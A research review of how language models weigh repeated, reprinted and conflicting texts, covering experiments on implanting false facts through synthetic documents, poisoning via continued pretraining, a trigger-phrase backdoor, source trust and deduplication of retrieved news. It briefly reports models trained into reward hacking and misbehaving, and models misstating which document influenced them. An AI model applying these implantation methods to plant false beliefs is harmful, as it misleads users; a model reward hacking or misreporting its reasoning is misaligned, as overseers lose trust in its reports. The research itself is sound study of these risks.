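The formula doesn't depend on when the bridge actually opened. If the true year is 1934, the model in the top row is closest to the truth, but its loss is more than six times that of the model that matches the texts. The formula also doesn't distinguish independent reports from copies, so 900 rewordings of one brochure have the same effect as 900 separate investigations.

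When a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9, every user will still read 1931 if the software always picks the most likely answer. If the software instead picks answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, about one user in ten will read 1934.

Frequency should matter most when a model has no other basis for choosing an answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) creates this situation by training four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people have two biographies that disagree on one point, such as which university the person attended. The paper then tracks how the answer forms across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. A version trained on only one biography of each person grew more confident through the last layer. The version trained on contradictory biographies became less confident over roughly the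 last eight layers, as probability moved to competing answers. The formula predicts this when each answer appears equally often.

### Why models depart from the frequencies

Real questions rarely look like this, and a model's answers can differ from a simple count for several reasons. One is that models predict text in context. The year 1931 may be more likely after the opening of a travel guide, and 1934 after the heading of a set of council minutes. A model that learns both patterns fits the corpus better than one that always gives the same year. But a user's question usually resembles neither document, and small changes in it can affect the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that the phrasing of a question, or even unrelated prose beside it, could alter how far a model relied on what it had memorised.

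Models trained on conflicting claims also favour those in formal, well-spelled text, according to 2024 work by Li and others that Pham and colleagues cite. A well-edited tourist brochure may therefore influence a model more than an eyewitness account full of spelling mistakes.

A model must also fit a huge number of texts with a limited set of weights, so it benefits from learning patterns that hold across many of them. If other pages state that the firm that built the bridge was founded in 1933, a capable model might give 1931 less probability than its share of the texts. But models recall a fact better when it appears more often and when the model is larger, so a small model may learn 1931 and never learn the rarer date, 1934.

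Post-training then changes the probabilities again, which can correct well-known errors but may also make a common answer more dominant. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests that each have many good answers, such as a request to name a tree. Ninety-five per cent of the answers to that request were "oak". Across all the requests, the most popular answer made up 63 per cent of responses on average. It would have made up 12 per cent if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text. In open models with public intermediate versions, the largest shift towards the popular answers came when developers trained the model to imitate selected examples.

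Parikh counted how often a word appears anywhere, not how often people give it when asked to name a tree, so the 12 per cent figure may understate how much frequency explains. But the models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human answers. None of these answers was false, but if the same thing happens with disputed facts, a modest majority in the corpus could become a near-unanimous one among chatbots.

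### Random errors and consistent ones

In an experiment published in March 2026 and since revised, Krestnikov tested whether language models prefer correct answers when wrong ones are equally common in the training data. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

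A model that only matched frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent in either corpus. The table shows the actual results by number of parameters (weights).

| Parameters | Correct solution's share against all random errors | Pairwise score against random errors | Correct solution's share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
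| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured the correct solution over random errors by nine points, but did not favour it over the consistent false rule. The 48.8 per cent does not mean that the model preferred the false solutions, because these were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Where both solutions had the same length, the share was 49.3 per cent. The very low figures for small models are also partly an artefact, because these models assign probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

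The pairwise score in the third column, the measure researchers usually report, is how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are correct but cannot predict which of twelve errors the other half will contain. It gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each error about 4 per cent. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable. Krestnikov avoids this by summing the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred, an average of twelve per problem. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score exceeds 50 per cent by about four times as much as the summed share does.

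The first version of the paper argued that training compresses text, and that a mixture of false rules is harder to compress than one because the model must also store which rule applies to which problem. It relied on the pairwise score, which seemed to confirm this by rising from 47 to 79 per cent when the number of false rules rose from one to two. But the summed share stayed at 48 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the argument and then tried a single false rule that required the model to store more and more numbers. That test didn't show that harder-to-compress falsehoods lose more probability either. The paper is still called *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, but compression is now only its motivation.

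Whether the model could predict the error did make a difference. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54 to 57 per cent when the errors were random. It fell to between 43 and 45 per cent when a digit in the problem determined which error would appear, although the correct solution was still likelier than that particular error. For reasons not yet explained, a false rule that made only the first multiplication in a problem wrong lost some probability to the correct answer, even though the error was consistent.

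The frequency of errors mattered most when they all followed the same rule. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs. This rose to 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the rule. These pairwise scores are sound because a single rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors did less harm: with four of them for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency alone.

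Mathematics is a favourable case for the truth, though, because correct solutions to thousands of problems all support the same methods. The opening dates of other bridges reveal almost nothing about the one at Dunmoor, so the nine-point advantage may be smaller for isolated facts, if it exists at all. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every name had a fixed substitute, so that France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. The models assigned the true version a higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, which again shows no preference. With random substitutes, there were too many possible false paragraphs to calculate a fair score.

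Only the discouraging part of the result has some support outside mathematics. If a hundred people each misremember the year a bridge opened, their errors will scatter, and a model may do better than you would expect from the number of wrong answers. But when a hundred websites copy one brochure or repeat a coordinated narrative, their error is as consistent as a false rule. All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

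### Replacing facts a model already has

Developers often continue the pretraining of a finished model on newer text, so a model may be trained on a false claim after it has learned the true one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this with four open Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They then continued training the models on texts about these facts in the style of news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. The false claim appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the texts.

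When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half the texts were false, and over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were, with a peak of about 64 per cent in the largest model. (The detailed results do not support the paper's abstract, which reports a rate of over 55 per cent for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent false texts.) At an even split, the models gave the false answer less often than a new model would, presumably because their earlier training had included the true answer many times.

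The models mostly became wrong rather than unsure. Replies that matched neither answer made up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the total at every level, so false answers replaced correct ones. This category is an imperfect measure of doubt, since it includes garbled replies as well as undecided ones. But the models' internal probabilities moved in the same direction, often abruptly after a long period with little change. When asked for reasons, versions from early in the training defended their errors fluently, for example by saying that helium has four protons.

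Later versions still gave the false answers but justified them with repetitive or fragmentary text, which suggests that the training had damaged more than the model's knowledge of the 52 facts. Scores on a common-sense test also fell sharply, much further than in models trained the same way on true texts. The texts in this experiment covered only the chosen facts. In an ordinary update, texts about hockey equipment would be a tiny fraction of the data, and the rest would help to keep the model intact. The results are therefore better evidence that false text can override a model's existing knowledge than of how much false text that would take in practice.

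### How deeply models hold implanted facts

A model that calls the puck a ball may have learned only a phrase. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model can learn a false fact more deeply than that. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mix. The false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

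The researchers measured what they call belief depth in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the false fact it had learned in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Second, they checked whether the model kept to the false fact when they warned it that "you were just finetuned on something false" and when another model argued against it. Third, they compared the model's internal activity on the false fact with its activity on true statements.

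Except for the most absurd claims, the model usually used the implanted facts in its work and defended them in debates, and a standard detector of true and false statements usually classed them as true. More time to think didn't help, since in a reasoning model with implanted facts, no more than 10 per cent of the chains of reasoning switched from one answer to the other. But a stricter detector could still tell most implanted facts from genuine ones, apart from the most plausible. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

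In these experiments, models typically began to treat a falsehood as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that repeated it, each about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) long. That is many more than the 250 documents that can train a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but few compared with the output of a large propaganda network. A falsehood spread through pretraining data would probably need more repetitions, because these documents came all together at the end of training, with little to contradict them.

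Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents strengthened the effect considerably, which fits Krestnikov's results for consistent errors. Paraphrases of a single text were enough to change the model's answer to a direct question, but the model applied the claim in other tasks much more often after training on many kinds of document. A website that rewords a brochure can therefore help to spread the brochure's date, even if the model uses that date only to answer direct questions.

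Warnings had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and false, and in one version they listed the false parts. The notices weakened only the most absurd claims. The model could identify the documents as unreliable when asked, but still learned from them. A correction above an otherwise unchanged news story may likewise fail to stop a model from learning the error, although the researchers did not test this. An article that argues against a claim throughout could well have a different effect.

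Implanting a fact can also disturb a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things were real, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite" and the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same.

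A changed answer does not always mean that the old association has gone. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models then described it favourably. But when further training taught them to reward hack, they still began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as models not trained on the documents do. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations predictably but do not easily override existing ones.

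### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could in principle do better than count texts. Reliable statements help to predict other texts, so pretraining somewhat favors learning which sources are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023, showed that models can learn this. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then wrote definitions linking aliases to people and put one of two random tags before each definition to represent its source.

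In the first stage, the model trained on these definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition with the reliable tag said "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag always named the wrong person. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers about them. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a new tag for comparison. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had the reliable tag. Since the tags were meaningless strings, it could only have learned the difference in the first stage.

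The effect was small, and the researchers first noticed it in models with about a billion parameters. In one test, definitions with the new tag, which the model had not seen in the first stage, worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a broader interpretation, in which the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of the other texts it has seen.

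Slocum and colleagues found no such sensitivity in a more natural setting. They rewrote their false documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and the model learned the false facts equally well each time. The two results are compatible because the tags in the earlier experiment predicted truth perfectly across many examples, while in the later one no other source disputed the claim, so knowing who made it was less useful to the model.

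Ordinary pretraining also makes the lesson hard to learn, because it usually leaves out where a text came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model trained on a mix of unlabelled documents must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. An obvious remedy is to include the web address, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that doing so for most of pretraining let models learn more from the same amount of text. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found faster learning with addresses, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) traced the benefit to both the site's name and the rest of the address. These are gains in predicting text, and a model can predict a site's text well without treating the site as more or less trustworthy.

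The closest test of whether labels help a model choose between competing answers concerns geography. A model asked when the school year starts tends to answer September, which is right in the United States and wrong in Australia. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels for the web address, country and continent, then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, supplying the country as a label each time. Among models with 3 billion parameters, those trained with labels shifted correctly between two countries' answers in 24.1 per cent of cases, and those trained without them in 21.4 per cent. For smaller models the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent.

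The gain is modest, but it shows that recording where texts came from can help a model keep apart answers it would otherwise merge. However, both answers about the school year are true somewhere. To apply the method to the Dunmoor bridge, a model would also need to learn that council minutes are usually better evidence than brochures, which it can't learn from a label alone.

Finished models rank some sources above others, but researchers don't fully understand why. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) looked for an explanation in several public training datasets. For each news source, the researchers counted the documents that contained both its name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings. However, this is a crude measure of reputation, and the models' actual training data is not public, so the rankings could still come from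 the corpus in some less obvious way.

### What TruthfulQA can measure

TruthfulQA, released by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, was the first benchmark to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. It has 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models tended to do worse, as one would expect if they were better at reproducing what people write.

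Current models do much better, though recent scores for the leading ones are scarce. In an experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, scored about 85 per cent using retrieved documents. Such scores are hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online for years, so a model may have seen them in training. The questions also concern famous misconceptions that many pages now debunk, so the text consensus on some of them may already favour the truth. A benchmark of known errors also cannot test whether models repeat errors that nobody has noticed.

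*Layer of Truth* gives a more direct reason for caution. Churina and colleagues tested their altered models on TruthfulQA and on a test of helpful and harmless replies. Scores changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, although many of the models had learned the false claim that hockey players hit a ball.

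## How models weigh repeated and conflicting documents they retrieve

Search can give a model facts that its training data got wrong or left out. But software has to choose which texts to fetch, and the model then has to weigh them against each other and against what it learned in training.

### From a query to a verdict

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built a common kind of retrieval system and tested it on 1,635 disputed questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For each question, the system searches Google once for the claim and once for its denial, and takes the top ten results from each search. It keeps only the text of each page, dropping the web address and date. A small second model compares the paragraphs on each page with the question, and the system keeps the closest one. After irrelevant paragraphs are removed, about nine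 remain per question. The main model reads these and answers yes or no.

At Dunmoor, these steps would favour the brochure. A travel page that reads "The Dunmoor footbridge opened in 1931" answers the user's question in nearly the same words, while minutes that read "Resolved, that the new crossing be declared open" share few words with the question. Retrieval software also usually scores each page separately, so the tenth copy of the brochure ranks about as well as the first.

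Retrieval software can also return the same passage more than once. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes document collections that hold identical passages under different identifiers, so the ten best matches can include several copies of one passage. Many systems also combine a keyword search with a search by meaning. On one standard set of questions, the top ten results of two such methods overlapped by 32 per cent, and a system that simply joins the two lists passes on the shared documents twice. Standard tests can hide this problem because, as Cho and Lee point out in *RARE* (2026), they usually assume that documents are distinct, while real collections of financial reports, legal codes and patents are highly repetitive. Traditional search engines also take most of their news from a small number of popular outlets, according to audits reviewed in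 *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025).

Splitting a page into several records can make a model give it more weight, just as copying it can. Retrieval software often cuts long documents into pieces, and each piece can reach the model as a separate record. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took 160 words from one source that supported one of two answers, and gave them to four small open models in the same order, as either one record or four. The probability of the supported answer was 10 to 33 percentage points higher with four records. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. The direction of the effect was the same in a control that equalised the length and layout of the prompts. How finely a developer cuts documents therefore affects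 how much each source counts, probably without the developer intending it.

Paraphrases of a single document can also change a model's answer. In one experiment, Naphade gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answer. Paraphrases changed the answer in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, and distinct documents in 63 to 68 per cent. The advantage of paraphrases is less clear than it looks, because when an answer changed, it took about two paraphrases on average but only about one and a half distinct documents.

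The models' own explanations don't reliably show which documents influenced them. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced it most, and compared its answer with the document whose removal changed its probabilities most. The two matched for only 26 per cent of questions. A user therefore can't rely on such an explanation to find out whether a model has counted one source several times.

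### Which sources models prefer, and how repetition overrides this

A model might resist repetition if it gave more weight to better sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models weigh sources, using 7,440 conflicts about fictional subjects such as people, buildings and organisations. Because the subjects don't exist, the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each conflict consisted of two short tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the attributions shifted the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders, since models often favour an option because of its position.

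The models' preferences formed a consistent ranking, with government agencies first, newspapers next, and named people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Preferring institutions is a reasonable default, but it can fail when an institution has an interest in the answer, as a town council might when the question is whether its bridge is safe.

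Without labels, the tables give no reason to prefer either answer, so a careful judge would abstain. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 per cent. The highest probability was 59 per cent, from Qwen2.5 32B.

The researchers then tested whether numbers could overturn the ranking, by setting social media users against a government agency in three ways:

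| What supported the users' answer | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 |
| One table with both users' names on it | 6 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 |

In both versions with two tables, all 13 models switched from preferring the government's answer to preferring the users'. With one table and two names, they still preferred the government's. This comparison separates the effect of a majority from the effect of repetition. A second name can be evidence, because a second user might have checked the fact independently. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had about five times the effect of adding a second name.

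Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the answers back towards the government's, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. The study doesn't establish why, but a plausible reason is that the repeated table is still in the prompt, where it can affect the model's probabilities.

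Training worked better than prompting. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, unchanged as a teacher. They trained a second copy so that its answer to a prompt with a repeated table matched the teacher's answer to the same prompt without the repetition. This goal had a weight of 0.8 in the training loss, and keeping the second copy's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's had a weight of 0.2.

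This training, together with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. In conflicts between a government agency and a table with no source, the effect fell from 46 points to just under 10, and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, the effect fell from 33 points to 7. The training examples included only newspapers and named people, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

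However, the training taught the model to disregard a repeated table, but not how much weight to add for a genuine second source. It also preserves the teacher's source preferences, including any mistaken ones. The researchers tried it on only one model and don't know whether it would work on documents less tidy than their tables.

### Reprinted news as false confirmation

News reprints are harder to recognise than repeated tables, because each usually carries the name of the outlet that reprinted it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common reprints are in 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. They counted articles from different outlets as near-copies if they shared at least 60 per cent of their five-word sequences. They found that 18.9 per cent of the articles had a near-copy in the sample. The true share is probably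 higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the archive and many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs both articles carried the same news agency story, in 40 the outlets had the same owner, and in 22 one outlet had licensed the other's material or both had licensed it from a third. Eight pairs reproduced the same press release, and one came from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The other 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. Removing such text eliminated nearly all the false matches in the sample and left the overall share at 18.9 per cent.

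They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw either one report of each claim or several from different invented outlets. One version included a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note | Three reports in different words |
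|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, because the reports were their only evidence. The acceptance rates therefore show how much weight the models gave to the reports, not how well they detect lies. A reprint adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1), so a model should accept a claim as often after three reprints as after one report. Instead, the reprints raised acceptance by 65 percentage points for Llama and 69 for Microsoft's phi4. The rise was not statistically significant for the two Gemini models, though Flash already accepted nearly every claim backed by a single report, so its rate could not rise much.

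Both the repeated text and the outlets' names affected whether the models accepted a claim. When the same outlet printed all three copies, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. These two models also accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93 per cent of the claims when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

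The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims, although it had accepted 64 per cent when given a single report. This looks like an overreaction, because reprints of one wire story should count as one report, and Pro rejected true claims too. The requirement to answer true or false may explain much of this. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", Pro's answers were much more consistent: it was unsure about 89 per cent of the claims with one report and all of them with the note. Even with that option, it accepted 59 per cent when given three reprints without the note.

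Pro also responded more to notes that cast doubt on a claim than to notes that supported it. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100 to 36 per cent. A note that falsely described three reprints as independent had no significant effect. Notes therefore help this model only if they are correct, because a mistaken one could lead it to reject true news.

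A model that ignores such a note may not have understood it, or may have understood it without using it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) separates these possibilities in medicine, where several articles often report the same trial. In one task, a model picks which of two new reports has a given relation to the evidence it already has, such as coming from the same trial. In another, it combines the evidence into one judgement. The study found that models could recognise that a report was connected to earlier evidence and still count it as independent support.

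### Showing the model one report from each chain

If a model doesn't discount copies, software can remove them before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues group linked articles into chains and show the model only the earliest report from each. They tested this in a simulated month of news, in which a judge model decided which claims a smaller model would learn. Each false claim came from one article with ten reprints. Across four judge models, showing one report per chain lowered the acceptance rate for false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and the rate for true claims by no more than 4.2 points.

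The reduction was limited because the software recognised only 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints. If it misses each copy independently, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. The judge then receives at least two reports that seem independent. Publishing more copies raises this chance, which helps someone who wants to spread a false claim.

The software caught none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that counts an article as a copy if at least 60 per cent of its names, dates, numbers and quotations had already appeared in an earlier one. The test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists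 usually add details of their own.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted claims into real news articles and ran both tests on them. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, reworded | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
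| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The results for reprints look better than they should, because the researchers had used the same software to find those reprints. The results for reworded claims don't have this problem and are nearly as good. They were better than in the simulation partly because the software's misses were concentrated in a few stories. The smaller model, which was trained on whatever phi4 accepted, learned 16 per cent of the reprinted lies about invented people instead of 82 per cent.

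Removing the copies raised the share of true claims rejected by 2.4 points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama. Llama had accepted many true claims only because several outlets had reprinted them, and those claims had no more support than the reprinted lies. A rule that accepts any claim found in two chains would not be an adequate replacement for the judge. It rejected the half of the true claims that came from a single source, and it accepted 99 per cent of the lies from colluding sources.

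Colluding sources defeat this remedy because they agree on a false claim without copying each other's text. If the Dunmoor contractor paid two writers to produce separate articles about a successful inspection, the articles would have different names and quotations, and the software would find no copying. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if two different histories would leave identical texts, no program can always determine from the texts alone which reports share an origin. Ownership records, agency credits, publication times or shared errors could expose some of these connections.

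### When counting each source once makes answers worse

The opposite mistake is to discard reports that do add evidence. To measure both mistakes, researchers need cases in which they know exactly what each report is worth. Shao and colleagues built such cases from two sources that each issue three reports on a hidden fact. A source's impression of the fact is right with probability a, and each of its reports has a probability e of reversing that impression. A report is therefore right with probability

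a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The researchers chose a, the chance that a source's impression is correct, and e, the chance that a report misstates that impression, so that each report is always correct with probability 0.65. With a = 1 and e = 0.35, both sources' impressions are correct and every error arises separately in a report, so three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports. With a = 0.65 and e = 0, every error lies in the source's impression, so three reports count as only one. Between these extremes, when reports from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report counts as 0.53 of an independent report and the third as 0.18.

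The researchers gave four commercial models 2,976 cases, with the probabilities, the six reports and the source of each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated a probability within 0.001 of the exact value in all but one or two cases. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time, which made them less accurate whenever the correlation was below 1.

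The loss was greatest when reports erred independently, because each discarded report was then as informative as the one the models kept. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false and all six reports say it is true. The odds that it is true are then 1.86⁶, or about 41 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.976. Counting only one report per source gives odds of 1.86², or a probability of 0.775. The instruction can also reverse the answer. If the earliest report from each source says "false" and the other four say "true", the probability that the fact is true is 0.775 based on all six reports, but 0.225 based on the two earliest.

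Across all cases with independent errors, the average squared difference between these two models' answers and the exact probabilities was almost zero without the instruction. The instruction added 0.044, which increased the expected squared error of their predictions by about a third. Using the majority answer from each source instead of the earliest report would have added only 0.019.

The same instruction helped models that had been weighing the reports badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. When three reports only repeated one source's impression, Haiku counted them as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 in these cases but increased it by the same amount when the reports erred independently. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, often ignoring them and repeating the starting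 probability. It rarely followed the instruction, yet its error with independent reports fell by 0.014.

A developer therefore needs to test such an instruction on the model that will receive it. Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that rewordings add nothing and that other reports from the same source may add something. This note was safer, since it never increased a model's average error by more than 0.0002. But it helped less where models overcounted, reducing Haiku's error by only 0.003 when reports repeated their source's impression.

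The near-perfect results for Opus and Sol show that these models can calculate with a known degree of dependence, but not that they can work it out from texts. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol did in 435. No model could have reliably matched the exact answer without those figures, which people searching the web also lack.

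### Why duplicates barely matter for ordinary questions

One experiment seems to contradict the evidence that repetition sways models. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small and mid-sized open models on 1,900 questions about fictional events. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) Each prompt contained up to five documents from which a reader could work out the answer. The documents were identical copies, paraphrases of one document, or documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

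Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6 per cent of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1 per cent with five copies and 71.6 per cent with five paraphrases. Five documents from different genres raised the score to 87.8 per cent. The other models showed a similar pattern, apart from a few small gains and losses with copies and paraphrases.

The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ross and colleagues included no document that disputed the answer, so the model only had to find it. A model that misreads a document is likely to misread an identical copy too. In the experiments by Schuster, Liu and Metales and their colleagues, the model had to choose between rival answers or decide whether to believe a claim, and extra copies could change its decision. The correct answer in the fictional events test is also defined as the one in the documents, so if all five copies contained the same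 mistake, a model that repeated it would be marked correct.

Ross and colleagues attribute the benefit of varied documents to the variety of genres. A simpler explanation is that some genres state facts more clearly. Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.6 per cent of the time with a single encyclopedia entry and 61.9 per cent with a single social media post. Every set of five varied documents included an encyclopedia entry, which could account for most of the gain. Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with a single encyclopedia entry (82.4 per cent) than with five varied documents (80.1 per cent), though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. The researchers showed that the gain persists when no document contains the exact words of the answer, but this doesn't rule out differences in clarity.

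Using fictional events also removes the influence of what a model learned in training. On real subjects, a repeated error may reinforce one the model has already learned. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's wrong answer more often when they already rate it as plausible, even if plausible and implausible errors are equally frequent. A model trained on the hundred Dunmoor pages would therefore be more likely to adopt 1931 from another page than an equally wrong date it had never seen.

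Removing duplicates may help little when someone looks up an undisputed fact. It matters much more when the documents conflict or the claim is doubtful, which is often why someone asks for a fact-check.

### When a source withdraws its report

Sometimes the evidence changes after a model has answered, such as when a newspaper retracts a story. The model should then reconsider the remaining evidence, which may still support the same answer. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open-weight models do this.

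In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

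The models got every initial question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when it should stay the same. They often dropped a conclusion when only one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. When the researchers had the models write a brief explanation first, accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose to 74.5 per cent.

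Two harder tests of logical reasoning showed the same imbalance. In one, FOLIO, the models were right 30.9 per cent of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3 per cent when it should have changed. They had answered only 63 per cent of those questions correctly before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal didn't cause all of the failures. A test of tracking changing facts showed a slight imbalance in the other direction, so models don't always give up an answer too readily.

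Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of 3.2 points in the five models that received them. Training on examples raised it by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. Qwen3 14B rose from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent on the task of choosing a candidate. But training on that task alone added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the pattern of the task more than a general habit of reassessing evidence.

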